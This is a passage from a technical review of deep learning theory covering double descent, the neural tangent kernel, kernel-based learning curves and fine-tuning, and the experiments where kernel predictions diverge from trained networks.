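Early stopping had the predicted effect in nearly every test. It removed the peak in Spigler and colleagues' networks and in Nakkiran and colleagues' translation models. Early stopping also changes which model is best. In Advani and Saxe's teacher–student experiment, the best student after very long training had about five hidden units, while with early stopping a student with 34,430 did well. The one clear exception was ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, which kept their peak even when each network was stopped at its best moment. The theory of small eigenvalues does not obviously explain why.

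### Is the second descent an artefact of the horizontal axis?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that some published double descent curves combine two different experiments. Their clearest example is the decision trees in Belkin and colleagues' paper. A decision tree sorts examples into "leaves" by a series of yes-or-no questions. Belkin and colleagues enlarged a single tree until it had as many leaves as possible, then added parameters by averaging more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated this on 10,000 MNIST images and varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves gave an ordinary U-shaped or flattening error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. By switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, they could move or remove the peak.

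For linear regression the switch is hidden. Curth and colleagues proved that once features outnumber the $n$ examples, the minimum-norm solution is the same as ordinary least squares on $n$ combined features, which the method builds from the inputs without using the labels. Further features improve those combinations but don't increase the number of coefficients to fit. Varying the number of combinations and the number of surplus features separately again gives two conventional curves, and alternating between them can produce any number of peaks at any chosen sizes.

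They also suggest a better horizontal axis, the *effective number of parameters*. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights $s(x)$ depend on the new input $x$. The effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of $\lVert s(x)\rVert^2$ over test inputs. For a method that averages the $k$ nearest examples, it equals $n/k$. It rises up to the threshold and then falls, and test error plotted against it is U-shaped.

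The objection holds for the trees, but for regression it redescribes the peak more than it refutes it. Random-matrix theory already attributes the peak to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. Using fewer than $n$ combined features discards those directions, so the theory would predict that it helps. The new axis is also close to the quantity it is meant to explain. For fixed weights and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the effective number multiplied by $\sigma^2/n$ equals the average variance of the predictions. Since that variance is a component of the error, plotting error against the effective number may well produce a simpler-looking curve.

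Curth and colleagues leave the question open for deep networks. The ResNet experiments have no visible switch, because only the width changes and the training procedure is the same on both sides of the peak. There could still be a hidden switch, because no exact fit exists below the threshold, while above it many exist and gradient descent finds one of them, much as in regression. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* discusses the more general complaint that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in any nonlinear model.

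### Language models

Scaling studies of language models, and of transformers that classify images, show no peak, but this is not much of a problem for the theory. Advani and Saxe point out that a network can't overtrain if it trains on each example only once. Each new example then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the *test* error, and there is no fixed training set whose noise the network could memorize.

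The threshold also depends on the size of the dataset. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly, with its roughly one million images and one thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks then in use had. Even at one parameter per word, a trillion words of text would put the threshold at a trillion parameters. These estimates are only a rough guide, since the MNIST results show that they can be far too high for structured data.

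A real test would train language models of increasing size repeatedly on a fixed text until the larger ones had memorized it. If the theory carries over, the peak should return at the size where memorization becomes possible, and stopping early should remove it. The translation transformers are a small-scale version of this test. They made repeated passes over at most 200,000 sentence pairs, and their test loss peaked without added noise. More data always helped when training stopped at the best time. Neither the random-features formulas nor effective model complexity predicts how many repetitions would produce the peak in a large language model.

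## What the neural tangent kernel predicts correctly

The random-features formulas describe networks with a frozen first layer. In 2018 theorists found a limit in which every layer trains but the mathematics is still that of linear regression. The theory uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, to predict the whole course of training as well as the final error.

### Linearizing a network around its starting weights

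Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network, taken here to be a single number. If training moves the weights only a short way from their starting values $\theta_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it is still a nonlinear function of $x$. It amounts to a linear regression in which the features of an input are the entries of its gradient, one for each weight in the network. The inner product of two such gradients is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK):

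$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

The kernel gives the effect that a training step on $x'$ has on the output at $x$. Take $P$ training examples and the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. A gradient step changes the weights by $-\eta\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\nabla f(x_i)$, and so it changes the output at $x$ by $-\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)(f(x_i)-y_i)$. Write $e$ for the list of errors on the training examples and $K$ for the $P\times P$ table of kernel values between them. When the steps are small,

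$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\eta K e,\qquad e(t)=e^{-\eta Kt}\,e(0),$$

where $t$ counts steps. At the end of training, the output at a new input is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^\top K^{-1}(y-f_0),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $f_0$ the initial outputs. Apart from the initial outputs, this is *kernel regression* without a ridge penalty. It is also the minimum-norm fit familiar from double descent, applied to the change in the weights.

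These formulas use only quantities available before training starts. They hold for a real network only if its gradients $\nabla f$ hardly change during training.

### Why the kernel stays fixed at infinite width

In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that this condition holds for fully connected networks of infinite width. At random initialization, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the random draw. The kernel then stays constant over any fixed period of training. The proof holds the data set fixed and takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. It also assumes a smooth nonlinear function, which excludes ReLU, but Jacot and colleagues thought this assumption unnecessary and used ReLU in their own experiments.

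The theorem assumes a particular scaling of the weights. Every weight starts as a standard Gaussian number, and each layer multiplies its sums by $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width of the layer below. One hidden layer is enough to see the effect:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x).$$

In a network with $n$ hidden units, the gradient with respect to any one weight is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so training moves each weight by about that much. Each unit then changes the output by about $1/\sqrt n \times 1/\sqrt n = 1/n$, and the $n$ changes add up to order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The kernel is also a sum over the units, but each term changes by only a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the whole kernel changes by at most a fraction of that order. A wide network can therefore fit its training set while every unit stays close to its initial state, which is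 called the lazy regime.

### Two eigenvalues, two speeds

Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training examples. The equation for $e(t)$ predicts that each pattern keeps its shape during training and shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue.

Suppose the two eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1. After 46 steps, only 1% of the first component is left, but 95% of the second is. The second takes 4,600 steps to fall to 1%, a hundred times as long. A higher learning rate speeds up the second component, but an actual gradient step multiplies a component by $1-\eta\lambda$, so with $\eta$ above 2 the first component overshoots by more each time and grows.

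Jacot and colleagues tested the decay law on 512 MNIST digits. They chose the target so that the initial error lay entirely along the second eigenvector, whose eigenvalue was 0.00108. The theory predicts that this error halves about every 640 units of training time and that no other error appears. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks followed the prediction more closely.

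The narrower networks learned faster than predicted. Jacot and colleagues suggest that the kernel grows during training, which has the same effect as a larger learning rate. In a separate experiment, the kernel grew noticeably at width 500 and hardly at all at width 10,000. So the prediction seems to break down at small width because, as one would expect, the kernel doesn't stay fixed.

### Real networks compared with their linearizations

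Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) made the comparison much more thoroughly in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They first proved that if the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel, then the output of a network of width $n$ differs from that of its linearization by at most order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training. The change in the kernel has a bound of the same order.

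They then trained real networks of several kinds:

- a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, which learned to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 photographs;
- a convolutional network with 512 channels per layer, trained on 128 photographs;
- a fully connected network of width 2,048, trained on 50,000 MNIST digits;
- a wide residual network (a convolutional design with shortcuts between layers) with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of eight.

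For the first network, Lee and colleagues computed the trajectory from the kernel at initialization, without training anything, and compared it with the real run. The losses, the outputs for individual images and the paths of individual weights all agreed closely. This is strong evidence, because they fitted no constants and the intermediate quantities also matched the prediction. For the other three networks, they trained the linearized model alongside the real one. Those runs show that the networks were nearly linear in their weights, but not that anyone could have calculated the result in advance.

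The theory also predicts how much outputs will differ between networks with different random initializations. For 100 networks of width 8,192 trained on 128 examples, the mean and spread of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training.

The agreement improves with the width $n$. In networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 digits, the kernel changed during training by an amount closer to $1/n$ than to the bound's $1/\sqrt n$. The random difference between a finite network's kernel and the infinite-width kernel is larger, of order $1/\sqrt n$. A kernel measured on the actual network at initialization therefore gives better predictions than the infinite-width formula, as Lee and colleagues observed.

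These experiments used learning rates small enough for the continuous-time approximation, and most used few examples. The discrepancy grew as Lee and colleagues increased the data set from 32 to 4,096 examples, so a network wide enough for a small task may be too narrow for a large one. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing as long as training continues, and an early discrepancy can become large in narrower networks.

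### From eigenvalues to test error

Besides the training trajectory, the NTK can be used to predict the error on new data, through a formula for kernel regression with roots in work by Peter Sollich around 2000. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived the formula for the NTK in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020). Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan extended it to noisy labels in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (2021). The simplest form is in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021), by Simon, Dickens and colleagues.

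One first splits the kernel into *eigenfunctions* $\phi_i$, which are uncorrelated patterns over the whole distribution of inputs, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The target function is a sum of the same patterns with coefficients $v_i$. For $P$ training examples, ridge penalty $\delta$ and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, one solves the first equation below for the number $\kappa$ and puts it into the others:

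$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}=P,\qquad \mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},$$

$$\text{test error}=\frac{P}{P-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

The quantity $\mathcal L_i$, which Simon and colleagues call *learnability*, is the average share of component $i$ that the regression recovers. It is near 1 when $\lambda_i$ is much larger than $\kappa$ and near 0 when $\lambda_i$ is much smaller. More data lowers $\kappa$, so the regression recovers more components. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to $P$, the number of training examples, so for a fixed $P$ one component can be learned better only if others are learned less well. This sum rule is an exact theorem, while the error formula is an approximation that replaces the eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian features.

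The two eigenvalues from before illustrate the formula. Suppose 100 strong components have eigenvalue 1 and 100 weak components have eigenvalue 0.01, with no noise and no penalty. The target has total squared size 1, so a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| Examples | Share recovered, strong | Share recovered, weak | Error if the target is strong | Error if the target is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
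| 50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.0005 | 1.4 |

The same kernel works very well for one target, but with the weak target, the regression wrongly attributes the training data to strong components and does worse than it would with no data. The error of 5.0 at 100 examples is a double-descent peak, which appears when the eigenvalues drop sharply at an index close to the number of examples.

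Canatar and colleagues call the match between the target and the kernel's large-eigenvalue components *task-model alignment*, and they showed its effect on MNIST with the NTK of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were similar for two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. But the first task had more of its target in the leading components, and its error fell faster with more data. The formula closely matched both learning curves. It also matched learning curves on CIFAR-10, though with a Gaussian kernel instead of the NTK.

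Those tests concern kernel regression itself, but Bordelon and colleagues also trained networks of width 500 to 10,000 on artificial data and another network on MNIST, and the test errors agreed with the formula. Simon and colleagues also found agreement when they trained networks with four hidden layers of width 500 on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the agreement was still good when they reduced the width to 20, which is surprising because the theory assumes infinite width.

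For data spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the theory predicts that a network starts to learn patterns of degree $k$ (linear, quadratic and so on) only when it has about $d^k/k!$ examples, because there are about that many such patterns and they share one eigenvalue. Simon and colleagues have a related result for *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. For 21 bits, regression with the kernel of any fully connected network needs over 500,000 of the roughly two million possible strings to reduce its squared error to a quarter of the squared error from always guessing zero.

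The formula may also explain the "deep bootstrap". Nakkiran and others used this name in 2020 for their finding that a network's error after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of its training set until the network has nearly fitted that set. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, and while the penalty dominates $\kappa$, extra data has little effect. Simon and colleagues computed when extra data should start to matter for kernel regression on MNIST, and the prediction matched the experiment. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they showed only curves of the same shape, which is weaker evidence.

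In all these comparisons, the formula uses eigenfunctions and coefficients that depend on the full data distribution, including the labels. Bordelon and colleagues computed them for their MNIST curve from 8,000 images, training and test combined. Simon and colleagues estimated them from a large sample of training data. The match is good evidence that the formula is correct, but someone with only a small training set could not have used it to forecast the error.

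### Kernels from large pretrained networks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, removed this catch and moved to much larger networks. They took residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, most of them already trained on ImageNet, computed each network's gradients at those weights, and did ridge regression with the resulting kernel on new image data sets. To predict the test error they used *generalized cross-validation*, an estimator from the 1970s that needs only the training data:

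$$\text{predicted test error}=\frac{\text{training error}}{\left(\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s_i}\right)^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty and the $s_i$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel table divided by $P$. If the average in the denominator is 0.5, for example, the test error should be four times the training error. Random-matrix theory explains why this estimate should work. The average of $1/(\lambda+s_i)$ is the same kind of quantity that gave the double-descent curves, and in large problems it approaches $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a rescaled version of the $\kappa$ in the previous formula. Wei and colleagues proved that the estimator converges to the true error wherever a local form of the Marčenko–Pastur law holds. They could not check that law directly on photographs, but they checked that some of its measurable consequences agree with one another.

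Over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the truth, in both relative and absolute terms. They were nearly perfect for strong penalties and drifted slightly for weak ones. Wei and colleagues also tuned the penalty at each sample size and compared how quickly the predicted and the actual errors fell, as a power of the number of examples:

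| Network and data | Correlation of predicted with actual error | Predicted exponent | Actual exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 0.192 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.182 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained, Food-101 | 0.979 | 0.085 | 0.099 |

Rival theories did much worse on the same data, which makes the success more informative. Classical bounds based on the size of the fitted coefficients had correlations of the wrong sign, between −0.48 and −0.79, and wrongly implied that more data would hurt performance. An estimate based on the eigenvalues alone had correlations from 0.08 to 0.98, even though Wei and colleagues fitted its two constants to the test errors it was meant to predict.

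The eigenvalues alone do not predict how fast error falls with more data, because they leave out how well the kernel aligns with the labels. After pretraining, the kernels' eigenvalues decayed more slowly, which means the images were spread over more dimensions. That by itself would make learning harder, but better alignment with the labels more than made up for it. On CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues estimated the two effects separately and added them to predict the scaling exponent. The prediction was 0.016 for a ResNet-34 with random weights, where the measured value was 0.014, and 0.128 after pretraining, where it was 0.124. Doubling the data therefore lowers the error by about 1% with random weights and 8% after pretraining.

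The estimator needs the training error of a finished regression, so it can replace a test set but can't forecast a run that hasn't happened. It also predicts the error of kernel regression, not of the network under ordinary training. The two errors were fairly close on CIFAR-100, where the pretrained kernel misclassified 19.0% of test images and the network misclassified 15.9% after Wei and colleagues trained all of it further. When they fitted only a new last layer, the error was 33.9%. But the kernel's accuracy depends on features that the network learned on ImageNet, which the theory takes as given.

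### Fine-tuning a language model

If pretraining has already taught a model most of what it needs for a small task, further training on that task might not need to move the weights far. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They phrased each task as a blank to fill. For a film review, for instance, they might add "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

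The theorem of Jacot and colleagues doesn't cover fine-tuning, because pretrained weights aren't random. Malladi and colleagues proved a new theorem, assuming that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task when given a suitable prompt. Under this assumption, the error at the start of fine-tuning shrinks with width, so the weights barely have to move and the linearization holds. They also derived a kernel for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Early in training, Adam's step depends mainly on the sign of each gradient entry, so the new kernel uses the signs instead of the entries.

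Kernel regression came close to ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On eight of those 12, the fine-tuning run also behaved like a kernel method. With 16 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the kernel reached 88.3% on SST-2, a sentiment task, and fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, the kernel reached only 56.0%, while fine-tuning reached 80.3%. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points.

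The count of eight depends on lenient thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues chose by hand and advise readers not to rely on alone. A task passed the linearity test if the linearized model achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by an average relative distance below 2, although a distance of 1 already means a change as large as the entry itself. "Nearly linear" is a fair description of the best cases, such as SST-2, but it overstates how linear some of the others are.

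Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts for the failures, a plausible explanation but one they gave after seeing the results. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and some of the prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another produced ungrammatical text. On AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, fine-tuning with Adam did not follow the linearized path even though the kernel matched its accuracy, so comparing accuracies alone would have made the approximation look successful. They suspect that the best learning rate for that task was too large for the approximation.

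The kernel view also gives a reason why *LoRA*, a popular shortcut for fine-tuning, works. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix, built from two thin matrices. At the start, this randomly projects the full gradient onto fewer dimensions, which roughly preserves the inner products that make up the kernel. The kernel should therefore stay almost the same, and so should the result of training, provided that full fine-tuning was in the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally well on several tasks under plain gradient descent, as did kernel regression with a kernel computed from LoRA's gradients.

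## Where neural tangent kernel predictions failed

Most successes of the neural tangent kernel came from tests on very wide networks trained with small learning rates on small data sets, or from tests of kernel regression itself. If the infinite-width theory also described ordinary networks, their internal representations would stay close to their values at random initialization, the kernel would stay constant during training, and kernel regression would do as well on new data as the trained network. Experiments contradict all three predictions for the convolutional networks that people use on images.

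### Lazy and rich training

Even a narrow network can behave like its linearization. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training *lazy* if the model and its linearization follow nearly the same path until training stops. They showed that whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the model's output.

Take a model with one weight $w$ and output $\alpha(w^2-1)$, which starts at $w=1$ and has to reach an output of 3. If $\alpha=1$, the weight must move to 2, and the gradient $2\alpha w$ doubles on the way. If $\alpha=100$, a weight of 1.015 is enough, and the gradient changes by only 1.5%. For the squared error, a sufficient condition for lazy training is

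$$\rho=\lVert f_0-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert\nabla^2 f\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}\ll 1,$$

where $f_0$ stands for the initial outputs, $y$ for the targets, and the derivatives are with respect to the weights at initialization. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ divides $\rho$ by $\alpha$, provided the initial outputs stay near zero, so almost any smooth model becomes lazy at a large enough scale. Width can have the same effect without anyone intending it. In a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units, $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if one divides the sum over units by $\sqrt n$, but need not shrink if one divides by $n$.

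In *rich* training, the internal representations change substantially. Chizat and colleagues compared the two regimes by training small networks to imitate a teacher network with three hidden units. With small initial weights, the hidden units turned towards the teacher's three directions. With large initial weights, they hardly moved, although the network still fitted its training data. When the inputs had 100 dimensions, test error rose with the scale of the initial weights until it matched the linearized model's.

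### Why the limit rules out learned features

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) calculates how much a single training step changes the hidden layer. Under the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling that keeps the kernel fixed, the value of each hidden unit changes by only order $1/\sqrt n$. The similarity of two inputs in the hidden layer, which is the average over units of the product of their values, therefore also changes by order $1/\sqrt n$, and doesn't change at all at infinite width. If the output is instead divided by $n$ and the learning rate is raised in proportion to $n$, every unit changes by order 1.

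Yang and Hu considered all schemes in which the initial weights and the learning rate scale as powers of the width. They proved that if training neither blows up nor stalls as the width grows, the infinite network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers networks with tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. The default initialization in common software leads to a fixed kernel once the learning rate is small enough to keep the outputs finite.

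In the kernel limit, a network's representations stay as they were at random initialization. Pretraining therefore shouldn't help when people reuse a network by discarding its last layer and fitting a new one to its representations. Yang and Hu proved that in this limit pretraining doesn't help even if one fine-tunes the whole network. But in Wei and colleagues' tests, kernels taken from pretrained networks gained far more from extra data than kernels taken from randomly initialized ones.

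Yang and Hu also tested the kernel limit on two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as lists of numbers so that similar words get similar lists. They tested the lists on analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The kernel limit produced essentially random lists, in which American cities and states were mixed together. An infinitely wide network with the feature-learning scaling separated them and did better on the analogies. The second task was to recognize handwritten characters from a handful of examples, after training on many similar problems. This task keeps the last layer from one stage to the next, so earlier training can still help in the kernel limit, but the kernel limit still did far worse than the feature-learning network.

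On both tasks, finite networks approached the performance of the feature-learning limit as their width increased, so infinite width alone does not explain why the kernel predictions failed. However, this evidence comes from simple models, because Yang and Hu computed the limits exactly using a shortcut for linear networks with one hidden layer.

### Kernels against networks on photographs

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with real networks of 1,024 channels per layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks with SGD on the squared error and left out common aids such as data augmentation and weight decay. Some of the networks used *pooling*, which averages each feature over the whole image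 before the last layer. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly:

| Layers | Network without pooling | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Arora and colleagues report that networks beat kernels by 5 to 6 percentage points, which roughly matches the results for pooled networks with four or more layers. Kernels were more accurate at the shallowest depths, although the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data. The effect of depth is stronger evidence against the theory than the size of the gap. Without pooling, extra layers raised the networks' accuracy from 60% to 76%, while the kernel's accuracy stayed between 64%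 and 66%.

Kernel predictions can also be wrong about which depth is better. On an artificial task in *Is deeper better?* (2020), a network with seven hidden layers outperformed one with a single hidden layer when both used small learning rates, as their kernels predict. But the shallow network did better when each used its best learning rate.

Chizat and colleagues found a much larger gap on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced it into the lazy regime. A residual network reached 91.0% and 56.7%. But the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images correctly, and therefore much of the gap comes from failure to fit the data.

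Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) had the same problem in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. After more than ten million steps, their linearized network with pooling still had a training accuracy below 90% and a test accuracy of about 70%, lower than the exact infinite-width kernel's. Pooling makes the ratio between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues about a thousand times larger, and the components with small eigenvalues take extremely long to learn. The exact kernel solution avoids this problem, so Arora and colleagues' smaller gap is the better estimate of the accuracy lost by using a fixed kernel.

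Lee and colleagues then changed one training practice at a time. They started from networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate and no weight decay, the setting most favorable to the theory. There, the kernels beat fully connected networks and convolutional networks without pooling, and lost only to convolutional networks with pooling. Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed their gap with the kernels, so most of the gap came from variance between random initializations, which also raises the error near the double-descent peak.

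Two ordinary practices broke the match between networks and kernels:

- **Large learning rates.** The equivalence holds only below a critical learning rate. Going above it improved the accuracy of fully connected and pooled networks by one or two points, and that of one kind of convolutional network without pooling by five.
- **Weight decay.** This penalty pulls the weights towards zero, whereas a ridge penalty on the kernel pulls them towards their initial values. It added one or two points for every architecture. Together with early stopping, it added 10 to 15 points for convolutional networks without pooling, which then beat their kernels.

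Lee and colleagues also compared the NTK, which corresponds to training every layer of an infinitely wide network, with the kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer. With a carefully tuned ridge penalty, the last-layer kernel usually did better. In the infinite-width limit, then, training the hidden layers usually brought no benefit, although it is the main point of training a deep network.

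### The kernel changes, and the changes help

A gap in accuracy alone doesn't show that the kernel changed. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured the kernel of a 20-layer residual network throughout training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It changed quickly during the first two or three passes over the data, then more slowly at a steady rate. The slowdown also occurred when they kept the learning rate constant, so it was not just an effect of smaller steps.

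One experiment tested whether the kernel's changes during training mattered by training the network normally for a while, linearizing it at the weights it had reached, and then training only the linearized model. Linearizing after three or four passes through the training data cut the test error to a third or less of what it was with the initial kernel. Linearizing after 30 to 90 passes gave about the same error as ordinary training for all 200 passes.

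The theory assumes both infinite width and tiny learning steps, so either assumption could be at fault. To separate them, Fort and colleagues began with ordinary training, then switched to either a very low learning rate or the linearized model. If they switched during the first few passes through the data, training at the low learning rate still did better than the linearized model, so small steps alone were not enough to make the approximation work at that stage. If they switched later, the two gave similar results, so a kernel that the network has already adapted to the data can describe slow training from then on.

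Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute that there is a distinct early phase. They plotted the kernel's test error against training time, both on logarithmic scales. The kernel stayed nearly constant for about 140 batches, or half a pass over the data, and then improved at a uniform rate through the 32 passes they tracked. They note that their results are compatible with Fort and colleagues' measurements, which also show the kernel changing during training, and attribute the disagreement to the choice of scale.

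### Kernels gain less from more data

The better method at one data set size may be worse at a larger one, so Vyas and colleagues compared how fast the error falls as the data grow. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in images from CIFAR-5m, a collection of several million images made by a generative model. They fitted a power law to the test error of each of three models: the network, its infinite-width kernel, and the kernel computed from the actual network at initialization.

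| Model | Fitted exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Kernel of the network at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

All three models used the same optimizer and settings, with a learning rate below the critical value. The network kept its advantage when the experimenters changed the width to 16 or 1,024 (exponents of 0.276 and 0.279), tripled the learning rate (0.333) or divided it by ten (0.262). It also kept its advantage with full-batch training and without early stopping. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for every task. They studied two-class problems on two main data sets because larger kernel experiments required too much computation.

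They also tested whether a kernel learned early and then frozen could match the network. A kernel taken from a network after training on a data set performed about as well on that data set as the network did. But kernels frozen after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images improved with further data at an exponent of only about 0.10. To match the network, the kernel has to keep adapting as the data set grows, and a theory that takes the kernel as given can't predict how it will adapt.

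### Could the optimizer be to blame?

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, attributes much of the gap between the neural tangent kernel and real networks to the optimizer. The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, while most successful networks use Adam, which adapts the step size and averages recent gradients. Sernau argues that missing features do not fully explain the gap, because an infinitely wide layer of random units already contains every feature that training could have produced, provided the random weights cover all possible values. The last layer can then imitate feature learning by giving more weight to the useful units.

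The supporting experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps. Sernau replaced its fully connected blocks with alternatives of the same width. A standard NTK did worse than an ordinary block with a frozen first layer, although neither could learn features. A kernel based on a variant of Adam closely tracked the frozen block across a range of widths. This is good evidence that the optimizer accounts for part of the gap in that setting. It doesn't show that features are unimportant, because testing that would require a comparison with the fully trained block. Sernau expects the two to converge at infinite width but leaves the experiment to future work.

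The optimizer also can't explain the results on images. Vyas and colleagues trained the network and both kernels using SGD with momentum, and the network still gained more from additional data. Arora and colleagues trained their networks with plain SGD, and the networks still beat the kernels.

Sernau's theorem also doesn't account for the number of training examples. It concerns what the last layer can represent and where gradient descent can converge. Even when a kernel can represent a pattern, learning it can take an enormous number of examples, as in Simon and colleagues' parity task. Having a useful feature is little help if there are too few examples to distinguish it from infinitely many others.

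### How far kernels can go

The strongest evidence for kernels comes from training them on much more data. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) spread the calculation over many machines and reached five million examples, for which the table of kernel values takes up about 100 terabytes. Error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster for convolutional kernels with pooling than for simpler ones.

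On CIFAR-10, they expanded the training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images. Their best kernel then reached 91.2% accuracy, a record for a pure kernel method, while a network of the matching architecture reached 96.0%. This 4.8-point gap is slightly smaller than the 5.5 points Arora and colleagues found for 11 layers, but the kernel made more than twice as many mistakes as the network, compared with about a third more in the earlier study.

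Kernels were competitive in other comparisons. After training on 1.6 million CIFAR-5m images, a kernel classified 89.1% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 89.0% for a ResNet-18 trained on the same collection. The two have different architectures, so this does not directly test the theory. In predicting how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy, kernels beat the best published result on three of six tests and fell slightly short on the others. Infinite-width kernels are therefore useful methods, but a kernel can match a network's performance without describing the network well. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains between kernels and finite networks on CIFAR-10.

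### A correct theorem about a distant limit

None of these experiments refutes the theorem. Vyas and colleagues found that widening networks brought them closer to the limit but eventually made them worse. With 4,000 training images, the network's error fell at first and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was steeper on a second task with 1,000 images, where they could train networks with widths up to 4,096. Double descent does not explain the rise, because every network was large enough to fit its training data.

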